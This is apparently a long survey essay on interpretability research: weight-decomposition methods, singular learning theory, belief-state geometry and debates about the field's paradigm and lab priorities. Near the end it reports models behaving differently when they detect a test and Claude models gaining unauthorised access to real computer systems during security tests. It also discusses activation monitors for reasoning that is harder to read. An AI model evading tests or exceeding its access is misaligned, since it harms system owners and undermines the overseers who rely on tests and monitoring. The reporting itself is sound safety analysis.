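### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Take an invented layer with the weight matrix

W = [4 2; 3 −1]

French text reaches this layer as the activation (1, 1), and text about cooking as (1, −1). The layer treats the two topics separately, but you can't see this from the four weights, because every one of them affects the output for both. Now write W as the sum of

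P₁ = [3 3; 1 1] and P₂ = [1 −1; 2 −2]

For French text, P₁ gives (6, 2) and P₂ gives (0, 0), so removing P₂ from W wouldn't change the output. For cooking, P₁ gives (0, 0) and P₂ gives (2, 4). A French recipe, which has the activation (2, 0), needs both.

P₁ and P₂ are rank-one matrices, meaning that each reads one direction and writes one direction. W has rank two. There are many other ways to split W, but they do worse on at least one of the three properties:

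| Split | Adds up to W | Parts needed for French | Rank of each part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W as a single part | yes | 1 | 2 |
| One part per column | yes | 2 | 1 |
| P₁ and P₂ | yes | 1 | 1 |

The best split depends on the data. If the input were (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for cooking, the split by column would be best.

### Methods for toy models

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then keeps the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the output without the rest. On the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, APD produced one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could have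 found at most two components there. APD also found a component for each of 100 simple functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons. It still worked when the neurons were spread over two layers, but with more errors.

Each APD component was as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the choice of k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents that each belong to a single matrix. A second network predicts the importance g of every subcomponent on the current input, from 0 to 1, and SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

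m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may lose any share of its strength. Training penalises high values of g but requires the output to stay the same.

Removing random amounts catches errors that complete removal would miss. Suppose someone adds Q = [5 5; 0 0] and −Q to the split of W. The parts still add up to W, and removing both doesn't change the output. But removing only Q changes the output for French from (6, 2) to (−4, 2), so SPD can't treat them as unimportant.

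The largest network in the SPD experiments had three MLP layers. SPD contradicted one of APD's results. In the network with 50 neurons, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD produced a single component of rank 50 that every function uses, and the researchers now think APD's split came from a bad choice of the hyperparameter k. They had not been sure beforehand which answer was right, so even in this toy model they could check only some of the mechanisms.

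Other researchers soon tried variations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to transformers and describes a method by Chrisman and colleagues that reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model for the first time, one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. It removes random amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and also the amounts that do the most damage. VPD found 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average token needed about 205 of them.

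Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. One key subcomponent is active on the word "it", and another on words like "there" that often come before "is". The most useful results concern attention, which transcoders don't cover. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Removing any other query subcomponent in that layer didn't have this effect. Researchers usually label one head the "previous-token head", which would miss that several heads produce this behaviour together.

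The team also studied how the model closes a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. One search completely removed every subcomponent it classified as unnecessary. The 14 it kept predicted ">" correctly, but they failed completely once the adversary could restore parts of what the search had removed. For the similar prediction after "u", a search that included the adversary kept 162 subcomponents.

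The easier test, which switches off all the unimportant subcomponents, can also hide a step that matters. The team removed the attention outputs of layer 1 from a larger circuit for the same bracket. The probability of ">" stayed close to 1 in the easier test, but the same removal in the original model cut it from 0.547 to 0.015. In its announcement of VPD, read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team wrote that this casts some doubt on circuits found by most other methods. That seems fair, since the 87% faithfulness score for GPT-2 small's name circuit, for example, comes from a test that ablated every head outside the circuit at once.

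VPD has trouble meeting its own standard, though. The adversary searches step by step for removals that damage the model's predictions. After 20 steps, the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit meaningless noise in unused parts of the model, but they can't say how much robustness is enough.

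The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability:

| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random amounts of the unimportant ones removed | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it predicted equally well. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave 10% on this measure, so 12% for all of a model's decomposed matrices is respectable, although the two models are hard to compare. VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for a given number of active parts, but that advantage disappeared when the team trained the methods on matching objectives.

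### Splitting, spanning and the meaning of "feature"

Parameter decomposition is supposed to solve several problems with learned features, and the best evidence that it does concerns feature splitting. A transcoder with a larger dictionary can always divide a latent into narrower ones. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) suggests that parameter components can likely avoid this because they must add up to the original weights.

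That requirement isn't enough by itself. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, each giving the right output on that text, and then add one last component to make the total come out right. The result would be a lookup table with no relation to the model's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the method rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same when unimportant components are partly present. Thousands of invented components would interfere with one another and change the output.

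The experiments support this argument. In a toy network with a two-dimensional layer that passes its input on, SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents but used two. In the language model, the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use every time, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

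Even if the number of parts is stable, the parts themselves may differ. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when two VPD runs on this model started from different random seeds, the average cosine between a subcomponent's directions and their best match in the other run was only about 0.5. This can happen for harmless reasons. For example, P₁ and P₂ are the only sensible split when French and cooking occur separately, but if they always occurred together, any two rank-one matrices that add up to W would do. Still, VPD is well short of finding a single true set of mechanisms in the model.

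There is good evidence that splitting up the weights can recover computations spread across attention heads, but only weak evidence that it can recover those spread across layers. APD and SPD recovered mechanisms that spanned layers in toy networks. Each of VPD's subcomponents belongs to one matrix, so an algorithm has to group them afterwards. The algorithm grouped subcomponents for left angle brackets from two attention layers. But it groups only subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it could miss an induction circuit, whose parts act at different tokens.

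Whether splitting up the weights supplies the missing definition of "feature" is harder to assess. Braun and colleagues propose that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the model has a mechanism specifically for that combination. This is less circular than defining a feature as whatever the model represents, but it depends on what counts as one simple mechanism. Low rank is an imperfect guide to simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed rank-one subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the value they read from their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, like the two poles of a gated neuron. They added a penalty on frequent use to separate such jobs, but say nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is.

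### Editing the weights

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons and replaced its output direction with the one for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. However, an ordinary fine-tuning method did the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The team also admits it chose an easy case.

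Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test on a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. They decomposed only the mechanisms for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". They put everything the model never uses on those prompts into one large leftover component per matrix. They then swapped the output directions between the two prompts in two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried. The model now predicted "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised the subcomponents for swapping, so the swap tested a real prediction, though only about two short memorised phrases.

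The same approach is useful for larger subjects. For CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, it found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well but failed at English and Python.

### Larger models

VPD was announced as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The largest models in the work described so far have around 100 million parameters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* puts this at one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models that have public sparse autoencoders.

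*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. A judge model had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four on which a component was active and one taken from another component. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 20% of the time for VPD, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for the paper's own method, ASPD. The results come from a rival team, and VPD was designed to decompose a whole model at once, but they are a reason to doubt that VPD is ready for larger models.

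ASPD ties each weight component to a feature in the activations. The same sparse code must reconstruct the residual stream and select the active components, which together must reproduce the matrix's output. Cao and colleagues applied it to models with up to 8 billion parameters, one matrix at a time. In GPT-2 small, it recovered components for several known steps of the name circuit, including induction and S-inhibition, without using labels.

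To make the method work on larger models, Cao and colleagues dropped two of VPD's requirements: that the components add up to the original weights, and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Including these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their results, but they are the ones that rule out the lookup table. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the version that works on the largest models is also the closest to the methods that parameter decomposition was supposed to replace.

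### Objections to Sharkey's case

Adam Shai raised this similarity in a June 2025 comment on Sharkey's essay. He thought he could replace "parameters" with "activations" in much of the argument and present "Activation Decomposition" as a new paradigm, even though the field already does roughly that. He asked why decomposing parameters is so fundamentally different.

Sharkey replied that he had not called splitting up the weights a new paradigm, and that it resembles the older methods because it is meant to solve their problems. He expected it to differ in important ways, including by making ideas like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing. At least one difference is clear, which is that a model has a fixed set of weights, limiting how they can be divided, while a dictionary of activations can keep growing. The tests of splitting suggest that this difference matters in practice, but only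 for methods that enforce the limit.

Sharkey claimed that a decomposition can't miss any mechanisms, because at worst some components are not as minimal or simple as they could be. Another commenter objected that researchers might explain many small components and be left with a big one they can't explain. This is a good objection, since a mechanism in an unexplained component is missing from the explanation even if it is present in the sum of the components. Later methods have such a leftover. VPD keeps it small and trains the model to work without it, and the loss of 2.72 without the leftover shows that little is hidden there. In the numpy experiment, however, the leftover contains nearly the whole model.

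A third, otherwise enthusiastic commenter asked what happens if two unrelated mechanisms both need the full value of the same weight. If that weight is 4, two components can't each contain 4 and still add up to 4. The commenter worried that with enough overlap, the only valid component would be the whole model. The output matrix in the toy network with 50 neurons is a mild case, because all 100 functions use it and SPD leaves it in one piece. That much overlap doesn't seem typical of the four-layer language model, where an average token needs only about 2% of the subcomponents.

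Even a perfect list of subcomponents would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the subcomponents are pieces of matrices and affect one another through the nonlinear functions between those matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues can draw a graph of which subcomponents influenced the closing bracket, but no one could calculate the model's output from that graph without running the model.

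## Can theories of learning predict what is found inside models?

All the methods so far start with a finished model. A theory of learning would instead predict, from the training data and training process, what a model should contain before anyone looks inside. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this kind of prediction with an orchid that Charles Darwin examined in 1862. Its nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, so Darwin predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and someone found the moth more than forty years later.

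Training could make a model's mechanisms predictable. Because text often repeats phrases, a model that can copy them will make better predictions, so we might expect it to contain something like an induction head. But we can't tell from this argument which of several possible mechanisms the model will learn, or when.

### Singular learning theory

Many settings of a neural network's weights give exactly the same behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies how this redundancy affects learning.

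The theory imagines a learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities after seeing n training examples. The probability of the region around a particular solution is then proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Leaving out smaller terms,

F = nL + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss, so nL is its total loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within ε of the minimum over a range of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, λ is only 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

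Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50:

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 135 | 435 |
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,361 |
| 48,600 | 4,914 | 4,914 |
| 100,000 | 10,058 | 9,576 |

The solution with the lower F is more probable, and that is the simple solution until about 48,600 examples. The change is abrupt, since the simple solution is about 160 times as probable as the complex one at 48,000 examples, but the complex one is about 56 times as probable at 49,000. Under this theory, we should therefore expect learning to happen in stages, with sudden moves to more accurate and more complex solutions.

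Real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights step by step, and nobody has proved that it follows the same path as Bayesian learning. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found some evidence that it can, because both kinds of learning produced sudden changes in a toy model of superposition.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Wherever the estimate levelled off, they marked the end of a stage. Then they checked what the model had learned in each one:

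| Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

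The estimate of λ showed when something was changing, without anyone having to specify what to look for. But it couldn't show what the change was, and the researchers recognised the induction circuit because others had already described it. The estimate also fell during the third stage, whereas λ rises in the standard account of these jumps. A fall in λ at the same loss would also reduce F, but Hoogland and colleagues say there is no full theory of such stages.

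### Measuring the response to new data

To connect λ to particular parts of a model, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of something. One can estimate it without retraining the model, from random small changes to the weights:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

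Here φ is the rise in the model's overall loss when only that component's weights change, ℓ is the loss on one particular token, and L is the average loss. Suppose the weight changes to a head that raise overall loss the most also make the model especially bad at predicting the second half of a repeated phrase. The covariance is then positive and χ is negative, which suggests the head helps predict repeated phrases.

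Baker and colleagues calculated χ for many tokens and all 16 heads of a model like Hoogland's. The main patterns in the table separated the induction heads from heads that predict common phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context, using a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. It found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, including exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

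In theory, tokens should cluster when they follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons. Calculating those reasons from the data would require the true probability of every possible next token, so Gordon and colleagues had to find the clusters first and interpret them afterwards. Half the clusters matched latents from sparse autoencoders, which they take as support. This support is weaker than it seems, because sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable latents in models with random weights. Both methods may partly be detecting patterns in the text.

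### Training data for a chosen mechanism

A stronger test is to use susceptibilities to change what a model learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the effect of a small change in the data as

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in how much each kind of data counts, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the model's components. If one chooses a desired dμ, one can solve the equation backwards for dh.

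They first tried this on induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters. When they gave zero weight to the tokens the equation linked to induction, the heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave these tokens four times the normal weight, the heads formed sooner, and models often had three instead of one or two. The prediction was correct but not surprising, because Şahin and colleagues also weakened copying by ignoring the loss on tokens a model could copy, and they didn't need the theory to choose those tokens.

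In the second experiment, a small transformer had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. Every training example was consistent with two rules, one requiring proper nesting and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Only strings such as "())(", which the researchers left out of training, could show which rule a model had learned. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory predicts that the model should learn the one with the lower λ.

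Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise λ more for one rule than for the other. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end seemed to raise it more for nesting. When Wang and Murfet added more of these strings, λ rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting. All 100 newly trained models then learned to count. Both rules reject the added strings, so this result would have been hard to guess just by looking at them.

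The examples added to favour nesting raised average accuracy on the strings left out of training from 31% to 50%, so more models learned to nest. But λ didn't change as predicted. It should have risen for counting, but it fell for both rules, and much more for nesting. The researchers suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for the equation, which describes very small changes.

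*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the same equation to a much larger model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that scores answers for chatbot training. Such models tend to prefer long or heavily formatted answers. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer was longer or more formatted. It lowered accuracy by 14 points where the better answer had these features, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same data weights also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that the equation is useful in a large model, but it doesn't test whether the theory can predict the model's mechanisms, because its targets were benchmark losses rather than heads or circuits.

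### A comparison with a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested that link more directly in Pythia-1B. They first used ordinary interventions to find a bracket-matching circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers. Then, at 154 points in training, they compared the effect of ablating each component with how sharply the model's predictions changed when its weights moved slightly.

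Changes in a component's sensitivity and in the effect of ablating it had a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers compared the component's sensitivity with the typical effect of ablation across the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that all the components share, and is weak evidence about which components matter most. At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. This fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the team hadn't identified the circuit.

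Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. In this model, the standard sampling procedure moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were not really from the neighbourhood of the trained model. Earlier estimates in large models may have the same fault. Those estimates still seem to measure something real, since *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that they closely track how compressible Pythia models are, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so it is hard to say how accurate the estimates are.

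### Belief states and a predicted fractal

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, asks what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Suppose a machine endlessly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. The observer's probabilities for the three positions are called a belief state:

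| Digits seen so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | A random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In general, after seeing a token x, the observer updates the belief η by the rule

new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

Row i, column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that a process in state i prints x and moves to state j. In three rows of the table, the chance that the next digit is 0 is the same, but the beliefs differ. A good predictor must distinguish these beliefs because they lead to different predictions later.

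Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that transformers would represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generates their training data. They tested this on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. They trained a transformer on sequences from the process, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations formed the same fractal.

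A linear map with enough freedom might produce a fractal from almost anything, so the team ran several checks. The pattern developed gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, which generates two random bits and then their XOR, many different beliefs give the same next-token prediction. The full pattern appeared only when the team combined the streams from all layers. Distances between the representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

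Shai and colleagues' work is one of the best examples of predicting a model's internal structure before looking inside it. By contrast, researchers found the circles for weekdays and months by searching. But Shai and colleagues did not change the beliefs to test whether the model uses them, and their theory doesn't explain why the model represents them linearly. A hand-built transformer solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

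The theory is also hard to apply to natural text. The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states, so the researchers could calculate every correct belief, but nobody can write down the hidden process that generates internet text. Beliefs about that process would also need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify which parts the model would keep.

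Othello suggests what the theory might be missing. Shai and colleagues point out that a belief state in Othello is just a board position, because the board determines which moves are legal from then on. This helps explain why Othello-GPT represents the board. But in the theory's geometry, each possible board is a separate corner of an enormous shape. We couldn't predict from this geometry that a model would represent the squares one by one, or label discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

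### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a broader theory, which it calls learning mechanics, is already forming. It gives five kinds of evidence: simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width that simplify the mathematics, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across different networks and datasets.

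One of the laws concerns the learning rate η, the size of the steps in gradient descent. If the loss along one direction is cw²/2, each step changes w to

(1 − ηc) w

When the curvature c exceeds 2/η, the factor (1 − ηc) is below −1, so w overshoots by more each time. With η = 0.1 and c = 25, for example, w goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25. Yet in networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, the greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays close to it without training failing. Researchers can now explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in the first place.

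Other parts of the theory are already useful. Developers who scale a network's settings correctly with its width can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. Researchers can also forecast a large model's loss from smaller models. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in those forecasts, although the superposition account comes close for the effect of width.

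These results describe totals and averages, such as loss and curvature, and don't show what a particular head does. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that learning mechanics on its own is too low-level to explain meaning. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They consider interpretability still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

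They therefore want learning mechanics and interpretability to work together. Learning mechanics could establish when features should be linear or sparse, why training produces a circuit, and when that circuit should be confined to a few components. Interpretability could supply phenomena for the theory to explain. So far most of the help has gone from interpretability to theory. Researchers found induction heads and the circles in networks that do clock addition, and these findings then prompted theoretical work.

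The case for a theory of learning is convincing for simple networks and average quantities. For large language models, such a theory is still mostly a forecast, and Simon and colleagues expect developing it to take considerable time.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues are less optimistic about the present in their June 2026 position paper. They say the field is "far from having a scientific theory of AI" and that most interpretability research describes what a finished model computes without examining why it learned to compute it. They propose three abilities as signs of progress: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training to produce a chosen property. The bracket experiment is a small example of the third.

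A theory of learning could correctly predict a model's overall loss curve and still miss all the sudden improvements in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that a smooth loss curve can hide such improvements. They became visible only when the researchers separated the loss by type of example.

Studying training can also correct an explanation of a finished model. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of image, and they once seemed a promising place to start explaining the network. But later experiments showed that such neurons could harm performance, and researchers eventually traced them to an early stage of training. Someone who examined only the final network could easily have mistaken these leftover neurons for an important part of how it works.

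For models trained on natural text, the closest thing to a rule for predicting internal structure from training data is still Jack Merullo and colleagues' finding that linear maps tend to exist between names that often occur together. But the rule is narrow, and it came from experiments rather than from any of these theories.

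## Is the field before its first paradigm, in a crisis, or changing its aim?

Tan concluded that interpretability has several attempts at a paradigm but no good one. Other researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, which suggests that it has never had a paradigm. Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) that it has had one from the start. He thinks the field took its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind as a network of simple units.

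### An inherited paradigm

Sharkey's evidence is that the fields have much in common. In 1990 Paul Smolensky was already describing networks that add several representations together, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers collect the texts that most activate a neuron, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked in 1959 for the images that made a cell in a cat's brain fire. Ablation resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Some findings are also similar. Neuroscientists reported a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and AI researchers reported a neuron for Donald Trump in 2021.

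Within this paradigm Sharkey sees two smaller ones, which he calls waves:

| | First wave | Second wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | about 2012 to 2021 | from 2022 |
| Main object of study | neurons, mostly in image classifiers | directions in activation space |
| Typical contribution | showing that a network has understandable structure | finding understandable latents, or improving the method that finds them |
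| Source of the crisis | polysemantic neurons | splitting, absorption and the lack of a settled definition of "feature" |

Neuroscientists had observed cells with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, so Sharkey finds it curious that the same discovery in artificial networks caused a crisis. Sparse dictionary learning, which ended that crisis, was also an established method in neuroscience.

He dates the second crisis to 2025, and says Google DeepMind's poor results with sparse autoencoders were the last of the problems that brought it on. Another anomaly he identifies is that researchers have separate fixes for features spread across layers and features spread across attention heads, and the fixes don't fit together. He hoped parameter decomposition would help start a third wave.

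Kuhn thought that scientists in a crisis turn to philosophy and argue about fundamentals. Interpretability shows signs of this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges the field to examine its assumptions and concepts as well as the models it studies.

Some readers of Sharkey's essay doubted his history. One pointed out that scientists in almost every field turn something up or down to see what happens, so ablation is weak evidence that interpretability grew out of neuroscience. Another complained that he had left out explainable AI, the older research on explaining machine-learning systems' decisions, and that interpretability researchers keep repeating its mistakes.

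*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives a good example of such a mistake. It describes a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a classifier. The maps barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so they revealed little about what the network had learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with the labels of sparse autoencoder latents.

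### Words and facts

Much of this dispute is about words. Sharkey says a paradigm can exist without anyone being happy with it. One commenter replied that people use "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that the field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the questions that matter, and asked what word they should use instead. Tan suggested saying the field lacks good paradigms. Sharkey can accept that and still say the field inherited a paradigm. He also grants that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning, where its researchers are still fighting for recognition.

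Whether interpretability is in a crisis or before its first paradigm depends on whether its researchers once shared methods and standards that later proved inadequate. A crisis requires some earlier agreement, which a field before its first paradigm has never had. The current competition between approaches based on neurons, weights and theories of learning fits both descriptions.

The best evidence of earlier agreement comes from DeepMind's account of its own work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that in early 2024 they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, and that they found designs that did better on this measure. This looks like Kuhn's normal science, with a common method and many puzzles to solve. But the team now thinks it learned little in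 those months about whether the method could make models understandable, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant.

Even then, researchers had not agreed on what a feature was or how to choose between two explanations that passed the same tests. Sharkey's account therefore fits the field's tools better than its theories. It also does not easily explain the return to neurons in 2026. The second wave began because single neurons seemed too tangled to study, but if Cammarata is right, part of that problem came from how researchers had examined neurons.

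### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models behaving differently when they detect a test. It then looks for a measurable task on current models that can stand in for the problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

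One reason for the change is that models now do things that safety researchers could previously only imagine, so researchers can study those things directly. The other reason is disappointment with existing methods. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, dictionary methods still leave large errors that show no sign of going away, and most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of reasoning.

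Timing also matters to the team, which wants its work to be useful within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five. It calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to break whole models into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It has also begun to describe models at other levels of abstraction.

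Lindsey argues that developing monitors that read activations is more urgent than it was a few years ago. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

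Models have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in the test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into investigating such incidents, because they often raise the question of what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

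Neither announcement shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. A laboratory that expects dangerous models within five years has good reason to drop a fifteen-year project, even one it is sure would succeed. But the announcements do make it unlikely that the older approach was close to its goal, because both teams knew the methods well, had access to leading models, and still decided they would achieve more by doing something else.

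The new aim could eventually lead to a new paradigm, because a paradigm includes standards for judging work. A researcher who used to ask how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations might now ask whether the dictionary helps find a hidden goal. But two teams can agree on that test and still disagree about how models work. DeepMind advises researchers to use whatever works, including methods that never look inside the model. This advice helps them choose projects but doesn't provide a theory.

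One commenter on DeepMind's post thought this kind of planning would steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have found them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do. It admits it is hard to tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

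### The dispute over full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days after DeepMind's announcement. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to a program someone repaired by changing settings until it ran. The repair may fail at any time without warning. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, so researchers need to know why a method works to judge whether it will keep working.

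Gao also thinks that progress is measurable. The attention heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit have 1,664 channels in total. Gao's team trained new models with sparse circuits and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The team also used a somewhat harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text rather than over similar sentences.

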